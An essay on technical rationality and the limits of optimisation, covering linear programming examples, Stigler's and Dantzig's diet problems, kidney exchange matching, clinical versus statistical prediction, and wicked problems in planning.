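# Technical rationality and its limits: what optimisation and engineering can and cannot do about human problems

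## What technical rationality is and what is claimed for it

Technical rationality is the use of scientific theory and technique to find the best means to a given end. Engineers reason this way when they size the beams of a bridge, and physicians when they choose a drug for an infection they have identified. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers, planners and technologists have proposed extending the method to cities, economies and government, and other writers have objected that it fails there. Hardly anyone doubts that the method works on bridges. The dispute is mostly about whether it also works on problems such as poverty, war or a quarrel between neighbours. If it fails on them, it helps to know at which step.

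### Technical, instrumental and value rationality

The American philosopher Donald Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, described technical rationality as "instrumental problem solving made rigorous by the application of scientific theory and technique". He considered it the dominant view of what doctors, engineers and other professionals know, and he described it in order to criticise it. One of his examples shows the method at its best. A nutritionist finds that a diet lacks lysine, an amino acid, and recommends a supplement that contains it. The case fits a known scientific category, nobody disputes that the patient should be well nourished, and a remedy exists. A physician whose patient has something "not in the books" has no such category to fit the case into, and so has little standard technique to apply.

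Schön traced the view to Positivism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that empirical science is the only source of real knowledge about the world. Practical knowledge was a problem for Positivists because "How ought I to act?" is not a question of logic, and observation alone does not answer it. They responded by assuming agreement about ends. Once people agree on what they want, experiment can settle which means will bring it about. This reasoning is sound when people already agree, but it cannot produce the agreement.

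The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumental rationality from value rationality. Instrumental rationality, as later writers used his term, is choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Value rationality is acting on a value held for its own sake, whatever the results. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend, at some sacrifice and with nobody left to notice, is rational in the second sense because they can say what the value is and act on it consistently, even though the expected consequences give them no reason to keep the promise.

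Technical rationality is instrumental rationality that draws on science. A burglar who has learned from experience which windows are easy to force is instrumentally rational without needing any theory. The example also shows that instrumental rationality can serve bad ends. Max Horkheimer, among others, made this indifference to ends the centre of his attack on modern reason.

Some reasoning is neither technical nor value-rational. In *Reclaiming the Practical*, a study of how social workers think, Kondrat (1992) returned to Aristotle's distinction between technical reasoning, which presupposes its ends, and practical reasoning, which does not. Her example is a social worker who must reconcile a client's confidentiality with a legal duty to report danger. The worker cares about results, so this is not Weber's value rationality. But there is no fixed end to serve either, so the worker has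 to decide what to aim at and what to do in a single judgement.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

The most exact form of technical rationality is optimisation, which means finding the option that scores highest on a stated objective within stated constraints.

Choose x to maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here x stands for whatever the decision-maker can vary. The objective f is the quantity to make as large as possible (minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative). Each line gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must meet.

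In an invented example, a district health office can run clinic days in the villages or send nurses on rounds of home visits. A clinic day costs $2,000, uses one nurse-day and prevents three cases of illness. A round of visits costs $1,000, uses two nurse-days and prevents two cases. The office has $100,000 and 80 nurse-days. If it runs x₁ clinic days and x₂ rounds of visits, the problem is to maximise the number of cases prevented, 3x₁ + 2x₂, subject to the budget limit 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100 (in thousands of dollars) and the staffing limit x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 80, with neither x₁ nor x₂ below zero.

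Drawn on a graph, the permitted plans fill a four-sided area. Because every expression in the problem is a straight line, one of the corners is always at least as good as any other point, so there are only four plans to compare:

| Clinic days | Rounds of visits | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 40 | 20 | 160 |
| 0 | 40 | 80 |

The third plan scores best. Real problems have far too many corners to list, a difficulty the mathematician George Dantzig faced in 1947 while planning for the US Air Force with a desk calculator. His simplex algorithm starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a better score until no neighbour is better. In the clinic problem, it can start from doing nothing, move to 50 clinic days, then move to the mixed plan and stop.

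Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, recounts what Dantzig was reacting against. Commanders would claim to have considered all the alternatives when there were astronomically many, and Dantzig could find no direct link between their stated goals and the actions they ordered. His method supplied that link and was easy to apply elsewhere. To move from military to industrial planning, Dantzig recalled, one only had to "change the names of the columns and the rows". This ease is also a reason for care, because the arithmetic runs the same way even if the columns stand for the wrong things.

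Suppose the home visits reach housebound people, and somebody argues that preventing an illness among them should count for more. If each such case has weight w, the objective becomes 3x₁ + 2wx₂. The mixed plan is still the best for any w between 0.75 and 3. Two officials who disagree about whether w should be 1 or 2 can use the method to see that they don't need to settle the question to choose a plan. If w is above 3, the best plan is 40 rounds of visits and no clinics, but the algorithm cannot help them decide whether w should be 2 or 4.

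So people have to supply several things before any computing starts. They need a list of options, and if nobody thinks of training village volunteers, an algorithm cannot select it. They need an objective, including its weights, and a set of constraints. Some constraints are facts of nature, while others, like the $100,000, are somebody's earlier decision. They need estimates of what each option does, such as the three cases per clinic day, which may come from a careful trial or from a guess. And they must first have decided that illness is the problem to work on, rather than, say, the bad road that keeps villagers from the hospital.

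### Three claims of different strength

People who praise technical methods, and people who attack them, often have different claims in mind. It is worth keeping three apart:

- The universal claim: people can turn every human problem into a technical one and solve it.
- The conditional claim: people can solve every problem by technical means once they have fixed its goal.
- The modest claim: technical methods usually help.

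The claim that every human problem can be put in technical terms is an old one. Schön quotes Auguste Comte, the founder of Positivism, hoping for a technology that would be "also and primarily political and moral". A single human problem that cannot be put in technical terms would refute the claim.

The conditional claim is more careful, since it leaves the choice of goal to someone else. Schön found a popular version of it in the lesson that Americans drew from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The lesson was that any great objective is within reach if it is clearly defined and backed by a national commitment and unlimited resources. That version requires much more than a clear goal. Taken literally, the conditional claim is also false, because some clear goals are impossible. No technique can make every household earn more than the average household, for example. A sensible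 defender would claim only that where means to a fixed goal exist, technical methods are the way to find them. The remaining question is whether the goals people care about most can be fixed in advance without turning into different goals.

Whether the "usually" in the modest claim holds depends on which problems are counted. Schön reported a growing consensus, even among professional computer modellers, that their models had worked in inventory control and logistics but had generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice. He gave no tally and was writing in the early 1980s, so this is weak evidence about current tools. It does suggest that a single average over all problems would hide important differences between kinds of problem.

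The modest claim that technology can solve some problems can be true even if the universal claim that it can solve all of them is false, and people reason badly when they switch between the two. An enthusiast may say that technology will solve everything and, when challenged, defend the value of vaccines. A critic who shows that technology cannot solve everything may then treat this as a reason to doubt vaccines.

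### Who comes near the universal claim

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that solving a social problem by ordinary means requires persuading many people to behave differently, whereas the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple to mobilise once President Roosevelt had decided on it. He therefore suggested looking for inventions that avoid the need for persuasion.

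Alvin Weinberg thought several technological fixes already existed. In his view, mass production had made poverty solvable without the revolution Marx expected, and the hydrogen bomb had made large-scale war less attractive without making people kinder. A woman using an intra-uterine device had to make only one decision, instead of deciding every day to take a contraceptive pill. Safer cars would reduce deaths sooner than a campaign for better driving. He also mentioned free air conditioners for Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots had broken out the year before, though he called that idea fanciful.

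Weinberg claimed in print that "many" social problems admit of technological solutions, which is somewhat more than a modest claim but well short of a universal one. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads him as seeming to imply that technology would soon solve all social problems, but the 1966 essay does not support so strong a reading. Weinberg conceded there that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another", and gave the peace imposed by the bomb as his best example. He answered the question in his title by saying that technology would never replace social engineering, but would widen the social engineer's options and "buy time". Part of the discrepancy between Johnston's reading and the essay may come from Weinberg's audiences, since he was guarded with social scientists and more hopeful with engineering graduates.

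In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) declared that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve, and called artificial intelligence (AI) a "universal problem solver". He supported this with a list of problems and the inventions that solved them: starvation and the Green Revolution, darkness and electric light, pandemics and vaccines, isolation and the Internet. These examples are all successes, so they cannot show that there are no failures. Isolation is also an odd example, because either it is not a material problem or the word "material" excludes very little. A few lines later, Andreessen drops the word "material" and offers to solve any "real world problem".

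Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen qualifies his claims substantially. He says that techno-optimists are "not Utopians", that theirs is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that abundance leaves room for religion, politics and individual choices about how to live. He also rejects central planning, arguing that the knowledge needed to run an economy lies with the people nearest to each transaction. He therefore relies on inventions spread through markets to solve problems, and would oppose a planner with an objective function. He would also oppose Weinberg's social engineer, since he lists "social engineering" among his enemies. The list also includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "risk management", and it is hard to see how a philosophy with those enemies avoids being political.

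Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has the most sweeping slogan of the three. In a conversation at Stanford whose transcript McDowell (2026) published, he recalled the business plan he took to investors: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He explained that by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science, as well as medicine, although he now expects the benefits to spread well beyond both.

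He also named questions he would leave to others. He said a world without scarcity would need new economics, followed by the "even harder question" of virtue, meaning and purpose, for which he appealed to philosophers. In an earlier interview that PC Gamer quotes, he called the fair distribution of AI's benefits "more of a political question". He repeated the two steps in a Mint profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, where he also said of the future that "it's not all nirvana".

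Hassabis's position is harder to test than the other two. Weinberg and Andreessen pointed to particular inventions, and a reader can ask whether each one worked. Hassabis points to a machine that would produce the solutions, so today's unsolved problems do not refute him; he can reply that step one is unfinished. He also expects the machine to help formulate the questions. At a summit in New Delhi, as reported in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that true creativity in science includes formulating the right questions and hypotheses as well as solving a conjecture. If he is right, machines may come to supply some of what people must now bring to an optimisation problem. But the record so far comes largely from favourable cases. DeepMind began with games, he told the Stanford audience, partly because games have "clear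 objective functions", which a quarrel between neighbours does not have.

The universal claim appears more in slogans than in considered argument, and Andreessen and Hassabis make similar exceptions for questions about what people should want and who should get what. The claim is still worth testing, because a planner can act on it without asserting it, by skipping the steps at which it might fail.

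### The steps from a problem to a solution

Weinberg's example of water in Southern California illustrates those steps. He proposed to end the shortage by using nuclear power to remove the salt from seawater. To get from the shortage to such a plan, people have to take six steps, and the calculation comes between the fifth and sixth.

1. Framing: they decide what the problem is. Weinberg's technologist saw too little water, and his social engineer saw too much waste and too many people moving to a dry place.
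2. Aim: they decide what to pursue, whether that is green lawns for everyone who wants them or a habit of thrift.
3. Combined values: they find one objective to stand for farmers, city households and the northern counties whose water the south had been taking.
4. Measure: they pick a number to represent the aim. Weinberg's was a price, less than ten cents per thousand gallons for farm use.
5. Model: they describe the reactors, the coast and the water users in terms that a calculation can handle, including how much people will use once water is cheap.
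6. Application: they put the answer into effect among people who may not behave as the model assumed. Weinberg reported that some rice eaters in India preferred starvation to the wheat that America sent them.

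## Where calculation and engineering succeed

For some problems, people can take the first five of those steps quickly and without much argument. They agree on what is wrong, they have a number that represents their aim well, and somebody has already measured what each option does. They then only have to do a calculation, though it may be far too large to do by common sense. Some of the best results of technical methods come from problems like these. The search for a cheap diet is a good first example because a small version of it fits on half a page.

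### The cheapest adequate diet

Suppose a diet can contain only beans and greens. A portion of beans costs $2 and provides two units of protein and one of iron. A portion of greens costs $3 and provides one unit of protein and two of iron. A person needs at least eight units of protein and seven of iron. With x portions of beans and y portions of greens, the problem is to minimise the cost, 2x + 3y, subject to 2x + y ≥ 8 for protein and x + 2y ≥ 7 for iron, where x and y cannot be negative.

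As in the clinic problem, we only need to compare the corners. Someone who eats only beans needs seven portions to get enough iron, which cost $14. Someone who eats only greens needs eight portions to get enough protein, which cost $24. At the remaining corner, the diet meets both requirements exactly, so 2x + y = 8 and x + 2y = 7. Doubling the protein equation gives 4x + 2y = 16, and subtracting the iron equation leaves 3x = 9. So x = 3, y = 2 and the cost is $12.

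A short calculation proves that no adequate diet costs less. If we multiply the protein requirement by 1/3 and the iron requirement by 4/3, then add the two, the left-hand sides sum to 2x + 3y, which is the cost, and the right-hand sides sum to 12. Any diet that meets both requirements therefore costs at least $12. The multipliers also show that requiring one more unit of iron would add $1.33 to the bill, while one more unit of protein would add only 33 cents. This is useful to know if experts disagree about how much of each a person needs.

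The economist George Stigler published a full-sized version in 1945. He looked for the cheapest way to give a 154-pound man 3,000 calories a day, 70 grams of protein and a range of vitamins and minerals. *The Stigler diet* (Collins, 2012) lists the result for a year at 1939 prices: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. The simplex algorithm did not exist yet, so Stigler used a shortcut, which gave a cost of $39.93 a year.

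In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators applied Dantzig's new algorithm to Stigler's data on 77 foods. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that the work took about 120 person-days and gave a minimum cost of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's estimate. Stigler's judgement had been excellent, but nobody could know how close he had come until the clerks finished.

Stigler noted in a footnote that the low-cost diets official nutritionists recommended cost twice as much as his, and a government home economist whom Dantzig approached for data was still angry about it. Some of the extra cost presumably paid for meals that people would want to eat. But the price of a cheap, adequate diet is useful to know even if nobody enjoys the menu. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) explains that in the 1960s Mollie Orshansky proposed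 setting the American poverty line at three times that price, because the average family spent a third of its income on food.

Dantzig later used his own program to plan his diet. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and changed the objective from minimising cost to maximising fullness, which he measured as a food's weight minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into a computer and promised to eat whatever menu it produced. The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as containing no water, so the calculation counted its full weight, nearly two tons, as filling.

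Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, which he called the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day and, after he limited bran, the one after that included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took a few good ideas from the menus and designed a diet herself, on which he lost 22 pounds.

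The vinegar came from an error in the data, and the bouillon cubes from leaving out a constraint that everyone had thought too obvious to write down. Optimisation tends to expose such mistakes, because an option that looks better in the data than it is will rank at the top. Dantzig could see the absurdity at once and correct it by the next evening. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had warned him that they solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves", and those others cannot always reject the results.

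Later users learned from these failures. The textbook version in the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* sets a maximum as well as a minimum for each nutrient, and allows limits on servings to improve the menu. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) describes how such extensions have influenced dietitians seeking wholesome, low-cost meals.

### Matching kidney donors with patients

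Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but cannot. The donor's blood group may be wrong, or the patient may have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue. An exchange scheme arranges for such donors to give to one another's patients. It works in six steps:

1. Patients and their willing donors register as pairs.
2. Staff use blood groups and antibody tests to work out which donors could give to which patients.
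3. A computer lists the possible cycles. In a cycle of two, each donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a cycle of three, the donor in pair A gives to the patient in B, the donor in B to the patient in C, and the donor in C to the patient in A.
4. It also lists the possible chains. A chain starts with an altruistic donor who has no particular patient in mind. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, whose own donor gives to someone else, and the last kidney goes to a patient on the general waiting list.
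5. The computer selects the best combination of cycles and chains in which nobody gives or receives twice.
6. Hospitals run final tests and, if all is well, operate.

Selecting the combination is an optimisation problem, because taking the first available swap can reduce the total number of transplants. Suppose pair A could swap with pair B or pair C, while pair D could swap only with B. A coordinator who starts by swapping A with B arranges two transplants and leaves C and D unmatched. Swapping A with C and B with D would allow four transplants.

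Let each possible swap equal 1 if the scheme chooses it and 0 if not. The problem is to maximise 2AB + 2AC + 2BD, subject to AB + AC ≤ 1 and AB + BD ≤ 1, because pairs A and B can each take part only once. The best answer is AC = BD = 1 and AB = 0. Four pairs are easy to match by eye, but 281 patients registered with the British scheme in the year to March 2025.

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs the UK's living kidney sharing scheme. According to NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025), the scheme produced 810 transplants in the four years to March 2025, using cycles and chains of two or three transplants each. About 71% of the transplants identified by the matching went ahead, and 51% of registered patients received a kidney through the scheme. Five years after the operation, 91% of kidneys from paired exchange were still working, compared with 95% of those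 given directly to a relative or friend.

An altruistic donor's kidney can lead to more transplants if it starts a chain than if it goes straight to the waiting list. Between April 2016 and March 2025, 325 altruistic donors in the UK each gave one kidney straight to the waiting list, which made 325 transplants. Another 306 each gave one kidney to start a chain, which led to 780 transplants.

*OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, counts 6,419 transplants from living donors in the United States in 2024. About 1,500 of these (23.4%) came through exchanges. The National Kidney Registry, an American organisation that arranges exchanges, says it facilitated 1,744 transplants that year, so it must be counting something broader. Living donations rose slightly to 6,521 in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026).

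Kidney exchange comes close to what Alvin Weinberg hoped for from technology, because the donors have already volunteered and nobody has to be persuaded to be more generous. Patients, donors and surgeons all want more successful transplants, and these can be counted. The people running an exchange still have to make some value judgements, such as whether to give extra weight to patients who are hard to match, but the exchange can help many people even if they disagree about the weight.

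Kidney exchange has not ended the shortage of kidneys. Axios reports that about 94,000 Americans are waiting for one. In the UK, NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) puts the active waiting list for all organs at 8,280 people. An algorithm also cannot help patients when the pool contains no compatible donor. Among 96 patients in the British scheme whose antibodies react to practically every donor, only three received a transplant through it. And an exchange mainly helps people who can bring a donor. Lentine and colleagues found that Black patients make up 30.5% of the American adult waiting list but only 13.0% of those who receive a kidney from a living donor. Better matching would not remove that gap unless more of those patients had someone able to volunteer.

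### Formulas against expert judgement

Predicting what a person will do is much harder than testing whether a kidney is likely to suit a patient, and experts have often claimed that it requires experienced judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl examined that claim in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by comparing two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, which later researchers also called mechanical, a formula or table turns the same kind of facts into a prediction by fixed rules.

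*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with a typical case, parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers offenders for release after they have served half their maximum sentence. A board member who reads the file and forms an impression of the prisoner is using the clinical method. A clerk who adds a fixed number of points for each past conviction, and looks up how often people with that score have reoffended, is using the statistical method. Experts may still supply some of the facts for the statistical method, for example by interviewing the prisoner, because the dispute is over how to combine the facts.

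The best-known summary of the evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, a meta-analysis that pools the results of 136 earlier comparisons in health and human behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, there was little difference. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, reproduces a lower figure for the experts, at most 5%, but the meta-analysis's range is safer to use.

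An average advantage of 10% is modest, and in many comparisons the experts did about as well as the formula. Even then, there is a reason to use the formula if it takes less time. If a points table takes a minute to fill in and predicts as well as an hour of a psychologist's deliberation, using it gives the psychologist more time to treat patients.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that formulas did well in these contests but draws a narrower conclusion. His book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) is about what he calls mathematical rationality, a family of methods that took shape in the 1940s and 1950s and includes linear programming, game theory and randomised trials. The political scientist Henry Farrell sets out the argument in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* (Programmable Mutter).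 Recht holds that each method has a "sweet spot". Statistics, for example, is unnecessary if a treatment always works and useless if its results are too erratic to show any pattern, so it helps only in the cases in between.

Recht argues that statistical prediction beats expert judgement when there are clearly defined outcomes, good data and past cases that resemble the new one. But researchers need the same three conditions to compare the two methods, because they use past cases to build the formula and outcomes to check which method predicted better. So the comparisons are made where formulas are likely to do well, and they never cover other kinds of judgement.

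He also makes the stronger claim that once somebody can measure what allows people to outperform a machine, engineers can use that measurement to build a machine that outperforms people. If nobody can state the possible actions, the outcomes and how to measure them, "then we can't mechanize problem solving". On this view, tests of people against machines will eventually favour machines, because whatever makes a task easy to score also makes it easy to automate.

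Recht is right about the limits of the evidence. The 136 studies provide little evidence about a mediator's decision on how to begin a conversation between two quarrelling neighbours, because nobody has a rule for scoring how good a beginning is. More studies of predictions with known outcomes would not help.

Recht's argument does not explain away the results. Experts predict health and behaviour as part of their ordinary work, and in these studies they predicted the same outcomes as the formulas. A clear outcome made the comparison possible but did not determine which would do better, and experts outperformed the formulas in some studies. Nor does a rough measure of success quickly lead to automation. Self-driving cars took much longer than engineers expected, and Recht says that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome. His stronger claim is best read as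 a prediction about what engineers will eventually manage.

The hardest cases are decisions that depend only partly on a prediction. A formula may predict more accurately than a parole board whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. But an arrest is only a proxy for a new crime, and the board may also care about how much punishment the original crime deserved. If so, the better forecast should inform the board's decision, but the formula's accuracy does not show that it should replace the board.

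People are inconsistent, which gives defenders of formulas a good reply to anyone who takes Recht's point as a reason to trust unaided judgement. Suppose an assessor rates the same files twice, several months apart, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the differences are random, the ratings will correlate with the real outcome only 0.8 times (√0.64) as strongly as the assessor's settled opinions would. If those opinions would have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.4. A formula that gave each factor the assessor's usual weight every time could recover much of the lost accuracy without containing any new knowledge.

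This test also works where nobody can score accuracy. If a housing officer rates a family's need as urgent on Monday and moderate on Thursday, on the same facts, at least one rating is wrong, whatever the right answer is. So we can't assume the officer's judgement is good just because there is no rule for scoring it.

Consistency alone does not justify a formula, because a bad formula repeats the same mistake in every case. A nurse may also know something that the data may not record, such as that a patient has just lost the brother who drove him to his appointments. People can make their judgement more consistent without replacing it with a formula. Two officers can rate a file separately and average their scores, or everyone can answer the same written questions before giving an opinion.

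### Conditions for success

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in the journal *Nature* for recognising problems that technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, treats them as an answer to a question that Weinberg left open, namely how to tell such problems from those that require people to change their behaviour. As summarised by Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, the rules are:

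1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to assess its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine works very reliably because it deals with almost all of the important variables, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Most of what makes it work is in the vial, so it works in many different places. The best way to teach reading depends heavily on the setting. Researchers have not reached a consensus on it, and no method is as dependable as a vaccine. Researchers have studied both subjects extensively, so a lack of research does not explain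 the difference.

The rules also give sensible results in other cases. Kidney exchange satisfies them because a compatible kidney replaces the function of the failed ones, doctors can tell whether it is working, and transplant surgery was already routine when exchanges began. Weinberg's fanciful idea of giving air conditioners to Watts fails the cause-and-effect rule unless heat was the main cause of the riots. The result depends, however, on how people describe the problem. A measles vaccine embodies the solution to measles infection, but not to parents' distrust of the clinic that offers it.

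In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) start from the definition of optimisation rather than from cases. They point out that the options being ranked belong to a model of part of the world, and that the model may differ from the world itself. They identify three places where optimisation can break down, and inverting these gives three conditions for success.

Calculation needs an accurate model, and the failure to have one is called the object limit. Physicists' predictions about electrons match measurements to as many as 12 decimal places, whereas in research on IQ and success in life, a correlation above 0.5 counts as strong. The arithmetic works just as well on a bad model as on a good one, as Dantzig found when his diet model recommended 500 gallons of vinegar.

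Users must also be able to state what they want in a form that ranks the options. Carissimo and Korecki call the difficulty of doing this the objective limit. Optimising the choice of objective does not remove the difficulty, because that would require a further objective.

Their process limit concerns cases in which optimising something changes it. They imagine someone looking for the heaviest fish in a large aquarium by taking each one out and weighing it. Some fish defecate from fright and others eat from stress, so their weights change during the search. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules include no equivalent of this limit, which matters a good deal when the objects are people. Kidney matching largely avoids the problem because a patient's blood group stays the same whatever the computer selects, though some matches still fall through.

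Chip design may be the clearest engineering success of this kind, and engineers created many of the conditions for it themselves. Programmable Mutter recounts how designers simplified chip layouts by building them from standard cells. They then used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to reach a better one later. The resulting faster chips could run more demanding optimisation, which helped design the next chips. Machine learning has had similar success with protein folding and handwriting.

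Recht's explanation is that designers intended chips to be sealed off from their surroundings and perfectly controlled, whereas societies are neither. Daphne Koller, who found ways to bring computers closer to solving poker, told him that once she moved beyond games, understanding uncertainty mattered more than finding the best strategy. When she needed to include people in a simulation of a complex system, treating their decisions as random got her 90% of the way.

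Engineers can try to make the outside world more like a chip, and sometimes this is worth doing. Putting a fence around a factory's robots leaves engineers with fewer accidents to predict. Farrell mentions a more ambitious version for self-driving cars, taking human drivers and cyclists off the road. That would make self-driving much easier to engineer, but cyclists could no longer use the roads.

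## Deciding what the problem is

An engineer whose job is to make self-driving cars work sees cyclists as a hazard, while a town council that wants children to get to school safely sees the cars as the hazard. They would collect different data and consider different options, and they can't determine by calculation which description to start from.

### Naming and framing

Schön called deciding what the problem is, before anyone tries to solve it, problem setting. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, he divided it into naming what people will attend to and framing the context in which they will attend to it. In his example, professionals who know which road to build can use standard techniques to work out how to build it. Deciding which road to build is a different kind of task because it involves geography, finance and politics all at once. If the finished road unexpectedly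 destroys a neighbourhood, the professionals face uncertainty again.

Optimisation can weigh the considerations planners include, but it can't show them that they have left one out. Suppose a road through a neighbourhood costs $40 million to build, plus $20 million to buy and demolish 200 houses, while a road around it costs $70 million. Planners who minimise cost will go through the neighbourhood, and the cheaper its houses are, the stronger the case will look. If somebody points out that losing a home is worse than losing its price, the planners can use the same method to calculate that the road around is better if they value the extra loss at more than $50,000 a house.

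Some professions seem able to skip this work because they have a settled aim. The sociologist Nathan Glazer, whom Schön discusses, thought this was true of medicine (health), law (winning the case) and business (profit). He thought social workers and town planners had shifting aims and so could not build up scientific knowledge in the same way. Schön answered that the established professions have unsettled areas too. Kidney dialysis works, but it creates more demand for treatment than the nation is willing to pay for, and doctors do not learn in their training what to do about that.

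Schön pictured a high, hard ground where practitioners can rely on research, and a swamp below it that contains the problems people care about most. He exaggerated when he added that problems on the high ground are often relatively unimportant to society. Matching kidney donors with patients is a high-ground problem, and solving it saves lives.

Kinsella (2007), in *Technical rationality in Schön's reflective practice*, reads Schön as accepting research-based knowledge and objecting to confused ideas about what it can do in practice, although his account can look like an attack on science. Schön's own text supports this reading. He says that naming and framing create the conditions for using technical expertise, and he would have little reason to want those conditions if he thought the expertise worthless. On this reading, road engineers' knowledge is still useful, but it does not entitle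 them to decide alone which road to build.

### What wicked problems deny an optimiser

Ten years before Schön's book, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more sweeping argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of mathematics and engineering "tame" and those of social planning "wicked". Hoppe and Turnbull reproduce Rittel and Webber's ten defining properties of a wicked problem in *The politicality of problem structuring*. Because of these properties, an optimiser facing a wicked problem lacks four things.

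A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no complete list of possible solutions. People can explain it in many ways, and it may be a symptom of another problem. The district health office could write down two options and two limits, but a city worried about street crime can always add another option or decide that the real problem is unemployment.

Unlike the simplex algorithm, efforts to reduce crime have no definite stopping point. Planners could always do a little more, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

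The clerks who worked on Stigler's diet problem could prove that they had found the cheapest diet. Solutions to a wicked problem, by contrast, are good or bad rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. Their consequences also go on for years, so a housing programme that looks good today may look bad once the next generation has grown up in it.

When Dantzig's diet program returned 500 gallons of vinegar, he could reject the answer and run the program again. A city can't test a motorway this way, because the effects of building it are hard to undo. What it learns may not carry over to the next city either, since each wicked problem is essentially unique. Scientists aren't to blame when a hypothesis fails, but Rittel and Webber concluded that planners have "no right to be wrong", because they answer to the people whose lives they have changed.

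The claim about trials is too strong, because how much planners can learn by trial depends partly on the size of the steps they choose. A city can close a street to cars for a month with a few barriers, and a health office can train volunteers in three villages before it trains them in 300. Planners cannot learn everything from such trials, since people may behave differently when they know a change is temporary.

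### Poverty and its remedies

Rittel and Webber asked what it would take to state the problem of poverty. Poverty is partly low income, but that raises the question of what makes incomes low, and each answer points to a different remedy:

| Supposed cause | Remedy it suggests | What planners would study |
|---|---|---|
| A weak national or regional economy | Create jobs | Investment and vacancies |
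| A lack of skills | Improve schools and training | What pupils and workers can do |
| Poor physical or mental health | Improve health services | Illness and access to care |

Rittel and Webber mentioned several other candidates, including cultural deprivation and a lack of political skills. Planners who accept the second explanation have already decided to look for a solution in education, and must then ask what is wrong with the schools, which starts the process again. They concluded that finding the problem is the same thing as finding the solution. If so, planners cannot gather all the facts before looking for a remedy, because they need some idea of the remedy to know which facts to gather.

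The conclusion is right about how planners search, but it overstates how much the remedy depends on the cause. Some remedies work whatever the cause. A cash payment raises a family's income whether the family is poor because of illness or because the local factory closed. Evidence can also count against an explanation. If a well-run training course leaves people's earnings unchanged in a town with no vacancies, a lack of skills was probably not the main cause of their poverty.

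These replies still leave open what poverty is. Cash is a complete solution only if poverty means low income. Someone who thinks it also means having no say in how the town is run will see the payment as relief and want something else as well.

### When the remedy comes first

In the poverty example, people start with something that is wrong and look for its cause. The writer Evgeny Morozov thought that technologists often start with a fix instead. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he used the word "solutionism" for the habit of treating something as a problem because a neat technical fix for it is available. Cheap sensors, smartphones and social networks have made many such fixes possible. One of his examples is BinCam, a dustbin with a smartphone in its lid that photographs what people throw away and shares the pictures on Facebook, to put some pressure on households to recycle.

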